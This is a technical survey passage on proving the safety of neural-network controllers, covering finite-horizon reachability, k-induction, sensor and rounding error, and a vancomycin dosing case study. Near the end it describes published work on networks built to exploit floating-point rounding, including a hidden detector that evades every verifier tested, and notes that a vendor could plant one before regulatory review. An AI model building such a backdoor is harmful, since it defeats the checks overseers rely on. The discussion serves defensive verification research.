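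## Is a proof over a long finite horizon enough?

Comparing training set-ups by how many of their agents have a proved invariant only makes sense if a verifier can find invariants for most of the safe agents. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik write that invariance has proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics, and they prove safety for a fixed number of steps K instead. One cause of the difficulty, according to *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), is that the one-step condition concerns the network and its environment together, and tools built for networks alone usually cannot express the environment's part.

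Teuber and colleagues avoid this by checking the network separately from the plant, but they need a proved envelope to start from. Song and colleagues needed no envelope, but their sets for a six-variable vehicle were too small to cover a useful starting region. So the objection still applies to plants with more than a few state variables.

### Training for a longer and longer horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik train the controller so that a verifier can follow it for many steps. They represent the plant by a small ReLU network that approximates its equations. The program divides the starting region into cells, and in phase k of the training, α,β-CROWN computes for each cell a box that contains every state the loop can be in after k steps. If a box overlaps a bad region, the program adds a penalty to the usual reinforcement-learning objective. For a bad region from a to b and a box from ℓ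 to u, the penalty is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − ℓ, 0),

which is zero if the box lies entirely on one side of the bad region. Training for step k can spoil what the controller did safely at an earlier step. The program therefore keeps a list of cells whose boxes came close to a bad region in earlier phases, and continues to train on them.

The penalty for a late step passes through many copies of the controller and the plant, which takes a lot of memory, so the program reuses an earlier box, say the one for step 15, as the starting point for the next few steps. In lane following, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training at a 20-step horizon from 186 to 25 seconds. The program moves ahead several steps at a time because a controller trained only up to step k may bring the system to that step heading for an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

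Some cells may still fail after the last phase. The program groups them by the kind of violation, trains a copy of the controller for each group, and repeats this until every cell has a verified controller. Each run uses the controller assigned to its starting state throughout. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, a single controller was verified on only 74.7% of the starting region, while several together covered all of it.

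The table gives the number of steps for which the verifier could prove the whole starting region safe.

| Task | State variables | Controllers | Steps proved | Barrier-function baseline | Best of six baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 1 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 2 | 50 | 6 | 13 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 14 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 2 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
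| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | More than 1 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

Episodes last 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of an episode. The quadrotors' time step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The evidence for the rest of the episode comes from simulation. None of ten million sampled starts led to a failure within 500 steps, which puts the failure rate below about three in ten million at the 95% confidence level. This is a very strong test, but it doesn't prove that every start is safe. Because the proofs end long before the episodes do, they can't show that a controller has generalised beyond the length of its training episodes.

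The comparison with the baselines shows that ordinary safe reinforcement learning produces controllers that a verifier can follow for only a few steps, but it gives little evidence about invariance. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik did not search for an invariant set for any controller. Only one baseline uses barrier functions, whose level sets are meant to serve as invariant sets, and they measured it with the same step-by-step method as the others.

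Even that gap is smaller in places than the table suggests, because the count of steps ends as soon as one cell can't be proved safe. In lane following, the baselines stop at 7 or 8 steps, yet the verifier proved between 88.5% and 99.8% of their starting region safe for all 80 steps. For the planar quadrotor with moving obstacles, however, it could prove none of the starting region safe over 50 steps for five of the six baselines. The extra safety sometimes came with lower reward. In lane following, the verified controller earned a mean reward of 214, against 326 to 383 for the baselines.

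Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik concede that their guarantee is clearly weaker than invariance and call this a key limitation, but they argue that the guarantee is a practical substitute.

### Why the error grows with every step

A small example shows what makes long horizons difficult. Let p be a position and v a velocity, with

p⁺ = p + 0.5v

v⁺ = v + u, where u = −0.5p − 0.5v.

A ReLU network can compute this controller exactly. Both variables start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if |p| ≥ 2. The table compares the largest |p| the system can actually reach with the largest |p| in a computation that encloses the states in an axis-aligned box after every step.

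| Step | True maximum | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 5.89 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 17.3 |

The machine is safe, but the boxes touch the bad states at step 2. After one step, p can be 1.5 only if both variables started at 1, and v is then 0. The box also contains the state with p = 1.5 and v = 1, which no trajectory visits, and from there the next position is 2. Every later step adds more of these unreachable states. In the long run the boxes grow by 31% per step, while the true reachable set shrinks by about 13%.

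A nonlinear plant makes this worse, because the verifier's bounds on a sine or a product must hold over the whole box. A larger box gives looser bounds, which make the next box larger still.

The remedy is to track how each later state depends on the starting state. In the example, the position after two steps is 0.75p₀ + 0.75v₀, which is at most 1.5. For a nonlinear plant, the verifier can carry linear lower and upper bounds across the steps in the same way, but these also loosen as the horizon grows.

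*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, tightens the bounds by branch and bound over all steps at once. Its program, CLIPPER, joins T copies of the controller and the plant into one long computation and bounds the final state in terms of the starting state. If the bounds are too loose, it can divide the starting region or the input range of a single unit, as verifiers for a single network do. It can also split on the state at an intermediate step, for instance by separating runs whose position at step 15 is below some value from runs where it is above. Each half then needs bounds for a smaller set of states from that step on. CLIPPER uses gradients to estimate which split would improve the result most.

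On 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps, CLIPPER solved ten, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. For four of CLIPPER's ten, the requirement is false, so "solved" means only that the program computed the reach sets. It proved six of the eight true requirements. A cruise-control proof over 50 steps took CLIPPER half a second, while the four other tools that completed it took 10 to 111 seconds. With the same number of subproblems, splitting in the middle as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume but took 15% to 25% more time.

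No tool solved the 12-variable quadrotor problem over a 50-step horizon or the spacecraft docking problem over a 40-step horizon. CLIPPER still reports its results as axis-aligned boxes, which fit poorly when the set of states rotates. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, got the smallest final set on six problems, and CLIPPER got it on two.

Better bounds lengthen the horizon, but the proof usually still ends at step T. Occasionally, they can establish safety for all time. In the example, six steps multiply both variables by −0.42, so every trajectory is back inside the starting box at step 6. No trajectory enters a bad state on the way, and the same argument applies to every later block of six steps, so the machine is safe forever. This is a simple case of the fixpoint check of Bacci and colleagues, and a finite-horizon tool could add it with little extra work.

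### From k safe steps to all steps

k-induction offers another way from a finite proof to an unbounded one. Ordinary induction fails if the candidate set is simply "all states that are not bad". In the example, a state with p = 1.9 is not bad, but if v is large, the next one is. The usual answer is to look for a smaller set that also limits the velocity. k-induction keeps the original requirement and assumes more about the past. With F for one step of the closed loop and B for the bad states, it has two conditions:

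- Base: if x ∈ X₀, then x, F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) ∉ B.
- Step: for every state x, if x, F(x), …, Fᵏ⁻¹(x) ∉ B, then Fᵏ(x) ∉ B.

The base condition guarantees that the first k states of every run are safe. The step condition guarantees that any k safe states in a row are followed by another safe state, so every later state is safe too. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction.

For the example, the table shows how far the position can get after k safe states in a row, from any state whatever.

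| k | Largest next position |
|---|---|
| 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 1.56 |

At k = 5 the next position is always below 2, so the step condition holds. The base condition also holds, since the first five positions never exceed 1.5. A longer safe past helps because it excludes high speeds. For instance, a run through −2, 0.33 and 2 goes on to 2.75, but its position one step before −2 was about −4.4, which is unsafe.

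k-induction still establishes a safe invariant set, namely the states from which the loop stays safe for at least another k − 1 steps. In the example this is a polygon with at most ten sides, and nobody had to choose them.

k-induction can also fail for every k, even when the system is safe. The saturated controller from the first section starts in [−4, 4], and its bad states have |x| ≥ 10. From 5.01, which is outside the starting interval, the loop passes through 35 safe states before reaching a bad one, and from a state still closer to 5 it passes through more. So for every k, some run of k safe states is followed by a bad one. Checking that [−4, 4] is invariant proves safety in a single step. k-induction would work if we also declared every state with |x| ≥ 4.5 bad, but that amounts to choosing an invariant set by hand.

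### What k-induction has proved

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) builds k-induction into a tool called whiRL 2.0. For each k, the tool first looks for a violation within k steps of a starting state. If there is none, it tries to prove the k-step condition, and if that fails, it moves to k + 1.

Its main results concern liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. The tool uses a network verifier to check whether k successive states can all lack the good event, starting from any state. If they can't, the event occurs at least once in every k steps. Amir and colleagues applied this to Aurora, a network with 48 hidden units that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Earlier work had found that Aurora sometimes wrongly lowers its rate under excellent conditions. They proved in seconds that, while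 such conditions last, Aurora raises the rate at least once in every two steps. They also proved that under poor conditions it cuts the rate at least once in every five steps, but this took about four and a half hours because the verifier has to analyse five copies of the network.

The safety proof from this method used k = 1, so it needed only ordinary induction. It shows that Pensieve, a network that picks the resolution of streamed video, does not choose the highest resolution when downloads are slow and the buffer is short.

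In a side result, Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora to about the same reward, then used the verifier to find the poor conditions in which each copy fails to slow down. For some copies, failure depended on how much the recent measurements differed from each other, and for others on their absolute size. Copies with similar training rewards thus behaved differently on inputs outside training. This supports the general idea behind the 2021 claim, although it concerns new inputs rather than longer runs.

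In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues applied k-induction to a spacecraft that has to dock with another. The distance to the target does not fall at every step, so they proved the weaker property that after some k steps, either the distance or the speed has dropped by at least a fixed amount. Speed cannot drop forever, so the spacecraft must at some point move closer. They measured distance and speed as sums of absolute values to keep both piecewise linear.

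The proof covered positions up to 25 metres away in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. It needed 71 subregions, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. The longest proof took 72 minutes. But the property doesn't imply that the spacecraft arrives, or that it keeps to the speed limit. Mandal and colleagues leave a further condition for arrival to future work. Their argument also assumes the property holds in every state, but the spacecraft could in principle drift out of the region they checked.

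Mandal and colleagues could not complete the proof for the original controller with any k they tried. That controller sometimes flew steadily away from the target before turning round. The proof succeeded after they changed the reward, shortened the starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5, and reduced the hidden layers from 256 units to 20. They also tried reach sets, which never ended up inside the goal region, and a grid of cells, in which spurious paths led away from the target. A learned certificate similar to a Lyapunov function did prove both arrival and safety, for a controller trained together with it.

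### Tasks that end and tasks that run on

A finite proof is enough if every run is certain to end within the proved horizon, as in the docking proofs of Kresse and colleagues. *Closing the Loop* includes this condition in its definition of safety, which requires every run to reach the goal by step T and avoid the bad states until then. Moving obstacles are another reason to prefer a finite proof. The verifier can compare the box for each step with the obstacles' positions at that step, whereas an invariant set would need the time or those positions as extra state variables.

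The quadrotor proofs of Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik fall short of this standard because they cover at most one second of a ten-second episode. A drone must still hover or land after it reaches its goal, and a small invariant set around the goal could cover that phase.

Cruise control has no natural last step, so a finite proof does not rule out a late failure like the one at step 35 in the saturated example. A finite proof can still be useful if the car renews it while driving, for example by proving every second that the next five seconds are safe. But some renewal will eventually fail, and the car then needs a manoeuvre that it can complete within the time already proved safe and that ends in a small invariant set, meaning a state where it can safely remain, such as standing still off the road.

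## Does the certificate hold for the controller as built?

A verifier proves that a set is invariant for a system of equations. The machine reads imperfect sensors, computes with rounded numbers and moves in ways that the equations describe only roughly. Control engineers faced these gaps before they used neural networks. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) presents a method for designing controllers whose guarantees account for sampling, rounding and an imprecise plant model. With a trained network, each gap needs either a margin in the proof or an assumption that someone checks on the machine.

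### The plant model

Analyses usually allow for model error by including a bounded disturbance. For the saturated example, x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x) + w with |w| ≤ d, the largest invariant interval has half-width 5(1 − d), as derived in the first section.

| Disturbance bound d | Half-width of the certified set | Covers starts in [−4, 4]? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 4 | Just |
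| 0.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Above 0.8 | No set exists | No |

The same scheme covers errors in the model's constants. If the true growth factor is between 1.15 and 1.25, the model's error is at most 0.05|x|, which is 0.2 at the ends of [−4, 4]. The interval is still invariant, but with no margin. At a factor of 1.26, the unstable equilibrium moves inward to 3.85, and a machine that starts at 4 eventually fails.

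The proof assumes that d, the bound on the error in one step, is known. An engineer has to estimate d from measurements, which have the same limits as finite test runs, but bounding one step's error is usually easier than testing an endless run.

Some modelling assumptions are too strong for a small d to correct. The cruise-control proofs of Bacci and colleagues assume that the lead car always drives at 28 metres per second. If it braked at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 78 metres. The following car can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it would need 392 metres to stop from the same speed. If the gap between them were less than about 314 metres, no agent could avoid a crash.

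### Motion between control steps

A discrete-time invariant restricts the state only at the sampling times. For example, an undamped spring that completes exactly one oscillation per control step is back where it started at every sampling time, so every set of states is invariant in discrete time. But a spring that passes through its midpoint at each sample may swing three units out in between, passing through an unsafe state at two units that the proof does not cover.

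Verifiers can check the time between samples by computing a tube, a set that contains every state the plant passes through during a step. If the tubes from all states in the invariant set avoid the bad states, a plant that starts in the set is safe at every moment. The tubes may extend outside the invariant set, as long as the state is back inside by the next sample.

A simple tube requires only a bound on the state's speed. If the state moves no faster than L during a step of T seconds, it stays within LT/2 of the nearer of the two samples, so enlarging the invariant set by that distance covers the motion between them. For cars that approach each other at up to 8 metres per second, with steps of a tenth of a second, this adds 0.4 metres. Bounding the acceleration gives a much tighter result. If the acceleration is constant within each step and at most 1 metre per second squared, the gap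 dips at most T²/8, or 1.25 millimetres, below the smaller of the two sampled gaps. The motion between samples therefore hardly matters for cruise control, but it determines whether the certificate holds for the spring.

Recent discrete-time work differs on whether to check the states between time steps. Bacci and colleagues check the state only at whole steps, and so does the follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses their post operator. Song and colleagues only propose an enlargement to cover the states between steps. ReachECO, the repair program of Kresse and colleagues, uses tubes, which include those states.

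Controllers also run late, but a discrete-time proof assumes each step lasts exactly T seconds. Proofs in differential dynamic logic, like those behind the control envelopes described earlier, can let the plant run for any duration up to T. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) uses a related game logic for a vehicle that must reach a goal without passing it. The controller picks an acceleration, an opponent picks how long it lasts, from T/2 to T, and the proof covers every moment of that time.

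### Estimates instead of states

A controller acts on an estimate x + e of the true state x, where e is the error, so the one-step condition must hold for every x in the set and every error e that the sensors can produce.

How much error the certificate can tolerate depends on the controller. In the saturated example without other disturbances, [−4, 4] stays invariant for reading errors of up to 3.2. At x = 4, the lowest permitted reading is 0.8, which still produces a push of 0.8, and 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. An error in the push itself can be at most 0.2. The controller tolerates large reading errors because near the edge it needs little more than the right direction to push. Networks that switch between two actions can be more sensitive, and in the 2021 cruise-control experiments a small sensor error cut the number of certified agents from 20 to 5.

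Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the error as an opponent who always picks the worst permitted value. Let l(x) be positive outside the bad states and zero or negative inside them, for instance the distance to the nearest one. Their program computes

V(x, t) is the lowest value of l that the opponent can force, starting from x at time t, by the end of the horizon.

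The analysis computes V backwards in time on a grid of states. The states where V is zero or less at the start of the horizon form the backward reachable tube, from which the opponent can force a failure. A system that starts outside the tube stays safe for the whole horizon, including between control steps. If the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the actions it could take over all permitted estimates, and the opponent may choose any action within those bounds. This makes the tube larger than necessary but never too small, unless numerical errors on the grid shrink it.

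In one experiment, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from images taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues collected the network's errors on simulated runway images and set error bounds that covered a chosen share of them. With bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the errors, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds from the intended starting state. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but some controllers with other steering constants still passed.

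The proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.3% of errors. If the camera delivered ten images a second and errors were independent, almost half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one uncovered error. One large error doesn't necessarily cause a failure, but the guarantee no longer applies to that run.

In another experiment, a rover drives past obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. Its position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues compared a model predictive controller with a network trained to imitate it, over 5 seconds. The network's tube was larger, partly because the network imitated the controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its actions were loose. They also tested the original controller with 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state. These tests missed many of the unsafe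 states because random errors mostly cancel out. They then used the tubes to compute how long the rover can safely leave its lights off.

The method also gives tighter bounds than propagating boxes. In a simplified rover test, the tubes from NNV, a widely used set-based tool, had 1.9 times the volume of the method's tubes at a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times at 2.5 seconds. But the method's grids had about 100 points per variable, which is practical only for a few state variables. The results also cover only finite horizons. With fixed error bounds, the states outside the tube would form an invariant set if the tube stopped growing as the horizon lengthened, but Lin and colleagues do not test whether it does.

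### Rounded arithmetic

The proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of rounding on softsign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. The exact function never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value at 15.000003 is slightly lower than at 15.

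In proving that a set is invariant, rounding in the controller can be treated as one more disturbance. The proof checks a single step from every state in the set, so rounding errors do not accumulate in it. The interval [−4, 4] tolerates an error of 0.2 in the push, far more than rounding would cause in a network of two units. But the interval [−5, 5] has no margin. If the push is too weak by one ten-millionth at every step, a machine that starts at 5 reaches a bad state at step 89.

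*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) finds the same weakness in control envelopes, the sets of permitted actions that the earlier method relies on. Its simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which chooses a velocity v towards the wall and keeps it for at most T seconds. If the robot can only move forward, any v ≥ 0 with Tv ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic. At p = 0 it must choose a velocity of exactly zero, and the slightest error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because further errors can push the robot the rest of the way. If the robot can also reverse, it can aim slightly away from the wall, and the envelope then tolerates velocity errors of up to half the maximum speed.

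Their method has three parts:

1. Check that the envelope leaves at least one action in every state that stays safe under the worst permitted error.
2. Verify that the network's action, plus any permitted error, stays within the envelope.
3. Generate code whose rounding error is provably below the permitted one.

The code uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point, so the largest rounding error is known in advance. For a robot with a proved tolerance of 0.25, no number needed more than 17 bits, and the program took 30 machine cycles, compared with 68 when using 32 bits.

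An existing cruise-control envelope failed the first check because it relied on braking at exactly full strength. After Teuber and colleagues revised it, a network with 256 ReLU units passed with errors of up to 1.0 in the commanded acceleration. Verification took 9 minutes, compared with 2 minutes when no error was allowed. The two aircraft networks that had passed in exact arithmetic also passed with a small error, in under half an hour each. Their code needed 42 bits before fine-tuning. These proofs hold for unlimited time.

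Rounding errors are harder to handle when the network picks the action with the largest output, because near a tie even a small error can change the choice. If rounding changes each output by at most δ, the exact outputs still satisfy oⱼ − oₐ ≤ 2δ for the chosen action a and every action j. The encoding of Bacci and colleagues could allow for this by replacing the constraint oⱼ − oₐ ≤ 0 with oⱼ − oₐ ≤ 2δ, so that the program follows both actions near a tie.

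A network deliberately built to exploit rounding errors is a more serious problem. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted one verifier's claims and constructed networks that misled another. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a detector in an image classifier. The detector computes sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose results depend on rounding, and changes the classifier's behaviour according to the result. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time at one numerical precision and 0.11% at the other. Other versions of the detector reacted to the order of additions, which can depend on the processor or on how many images it handles at once. All eight verifiers they tested, including the β-CROWN method inside α,β-CROWN, missed the precision detector and the hardest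 of the order detectors.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector, but a vendor who submits a finished controller to a regulator could build one in. The regulator would have to specify the hardware, the precision and the order of operations, and verify the network for exactly that configuration.

Verifying the program code directly would avoid the mismatch, but current tools are far from able to do this. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

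### Random and top-scoring actions

During training, a policy with a few discrete actions usually picks its action at random, choosing action a with probability exp(oₐ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), where the o values are the network's outputs. The proofs of Bacci and colleagues cover the network that always takes the action with the highest output, so they do not apply to a controller that still picks actions at random in operation.

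Suppose the controller in the running example can only push by +1 or −1, and the push towards zero always has the higher score. If the controller always chooses that push, [−4, 4] is invariant. If it chooses at random and pushes the wrong way 1% of the time, a single mistake at x = 4 takes the state to 5.8, and pushing towards zero every time after that cannot bring it back. Starting from zero, four mistakes in a row take the state through 1, 2.2 and 3.64 to 5.37. The chance that four given pushes all go wrong is one in 100 million, but four mistakes in a row are certain to occur eventually if the run never ends.

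The formula never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. A safe invariant set for a random policy would therefore have to hold under every action in every state, so the proof would not depend on what the policy had learned. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps instead of a yes-or-no answer. Its program divides the reachable states into polyhedra until each action's probability varies little within each one. It then assumes the worst state and the worst probabilities in each polyhedron at every step.

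With octagons, the bound for the bouncing ball was zero over 20 steps. For cruise control, it ranged from 3.1% to 62% over seven steps, depending on the shapes and on how finely the program divided them. For a pendulum, it was 5.7% over six steps. These were typically the longest horizons the program could handle in three hours. For a machine that has to run indefinitely, switching off the random draw is simpler, provided the operator tests and verifies the resulting deterministic policy.

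### A certificate for drug dosing

*Vancomycert*, a 2026 case study, extends a proof about a model most of the way to a trained network. The network doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if blood levels get too high. Every 12 hours it receives the patient's drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and proposes a dose. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units, and learned from simulated patients under a rule-based controller.

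The patient model treats the body as a single volume V. After a dose D, the level rises and then falls:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The level peaks at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The contributions of all doses add up.

The network has to satisfy one condition: for every current level c up to the limit, c plus the peak level from the proposed dose must not exceed the limit. The exponentials in this condition are constants, so the condition is linear in the dose. For example, with kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, at 77% of the level that instant absorption would give. If the limit is 20 units and the current level is 12, the dose may be at most the amount that would raise the level by 10.3 units if absorbed instantly.

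The safety proof is an induction over the number of doses. If doses are at least t* apart, every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one is due, so the combined level from earlier doses can only fall after that. The total level therefore never exceeds its value at the time of the new dose plus that dose's peak, and the condition keeps this sum within the limit. The bound holds at every moment, so the proof needs no separate tube for the 12 hours between doses.

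| Link in the argument | How it is secured |
|---|---|
| The level stays within the limit after any number of doses | Proved in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step |
| The network satisfies the dose condition for all inputs in a fixed range | Checked by Marabou, a network verifier; Rocq accepts it as an axiom |
| Both tools use the same condition | Vehicle, a specification language, translates one text for both |
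| The patient follows the model with the constants entered | Assumed |
| The controller knows the exact drug level | Assumed |
| The computer's dose equals the real-number dose | Assumed |

Marabou gives Rocq no proof to check, so an error in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the result. The model also has no disturbance term. For a patient with no drug in the blood, the condition permits a dose that raises the drug level to exactly the limit of 20. If the patient's volume is a fifth smaller than the value entered, the same dose raises the level to 25. An error in the measured level is easier to cover, by running the check with the limit lowered by the largest possible error and giving no dose when the reading is above the lowered limit.

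The bounded total also counts only the doses the controller has given. Any drug already present at the start affects the first dose, but it is missing from the total and from the level that determines later doses. Adding a decreasing term for this drug would fix the problem, and the same induction would still work.

For the certificate to hold, the program that runs the network would also have to do two things. First, it would have to clip the inputs to the range Marabou checked, which was white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre and temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C. Many healthy adults have counts below 7,500, so a patient who recovers may leave that range. Second, it would have to treat very small doses as zero, because the network's output is always slightly positive and a patient exactly at the limit must receive nothing. Marabou can't handle the exact form of the condition,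 so in the last 1% below the limit the check requires only that the dose is smaller than a chosen threshold.

The proof sets no lower limit on the drug level, and the study did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. Because very small doses are treated as zero, a network that proposed only such doses would also pass.
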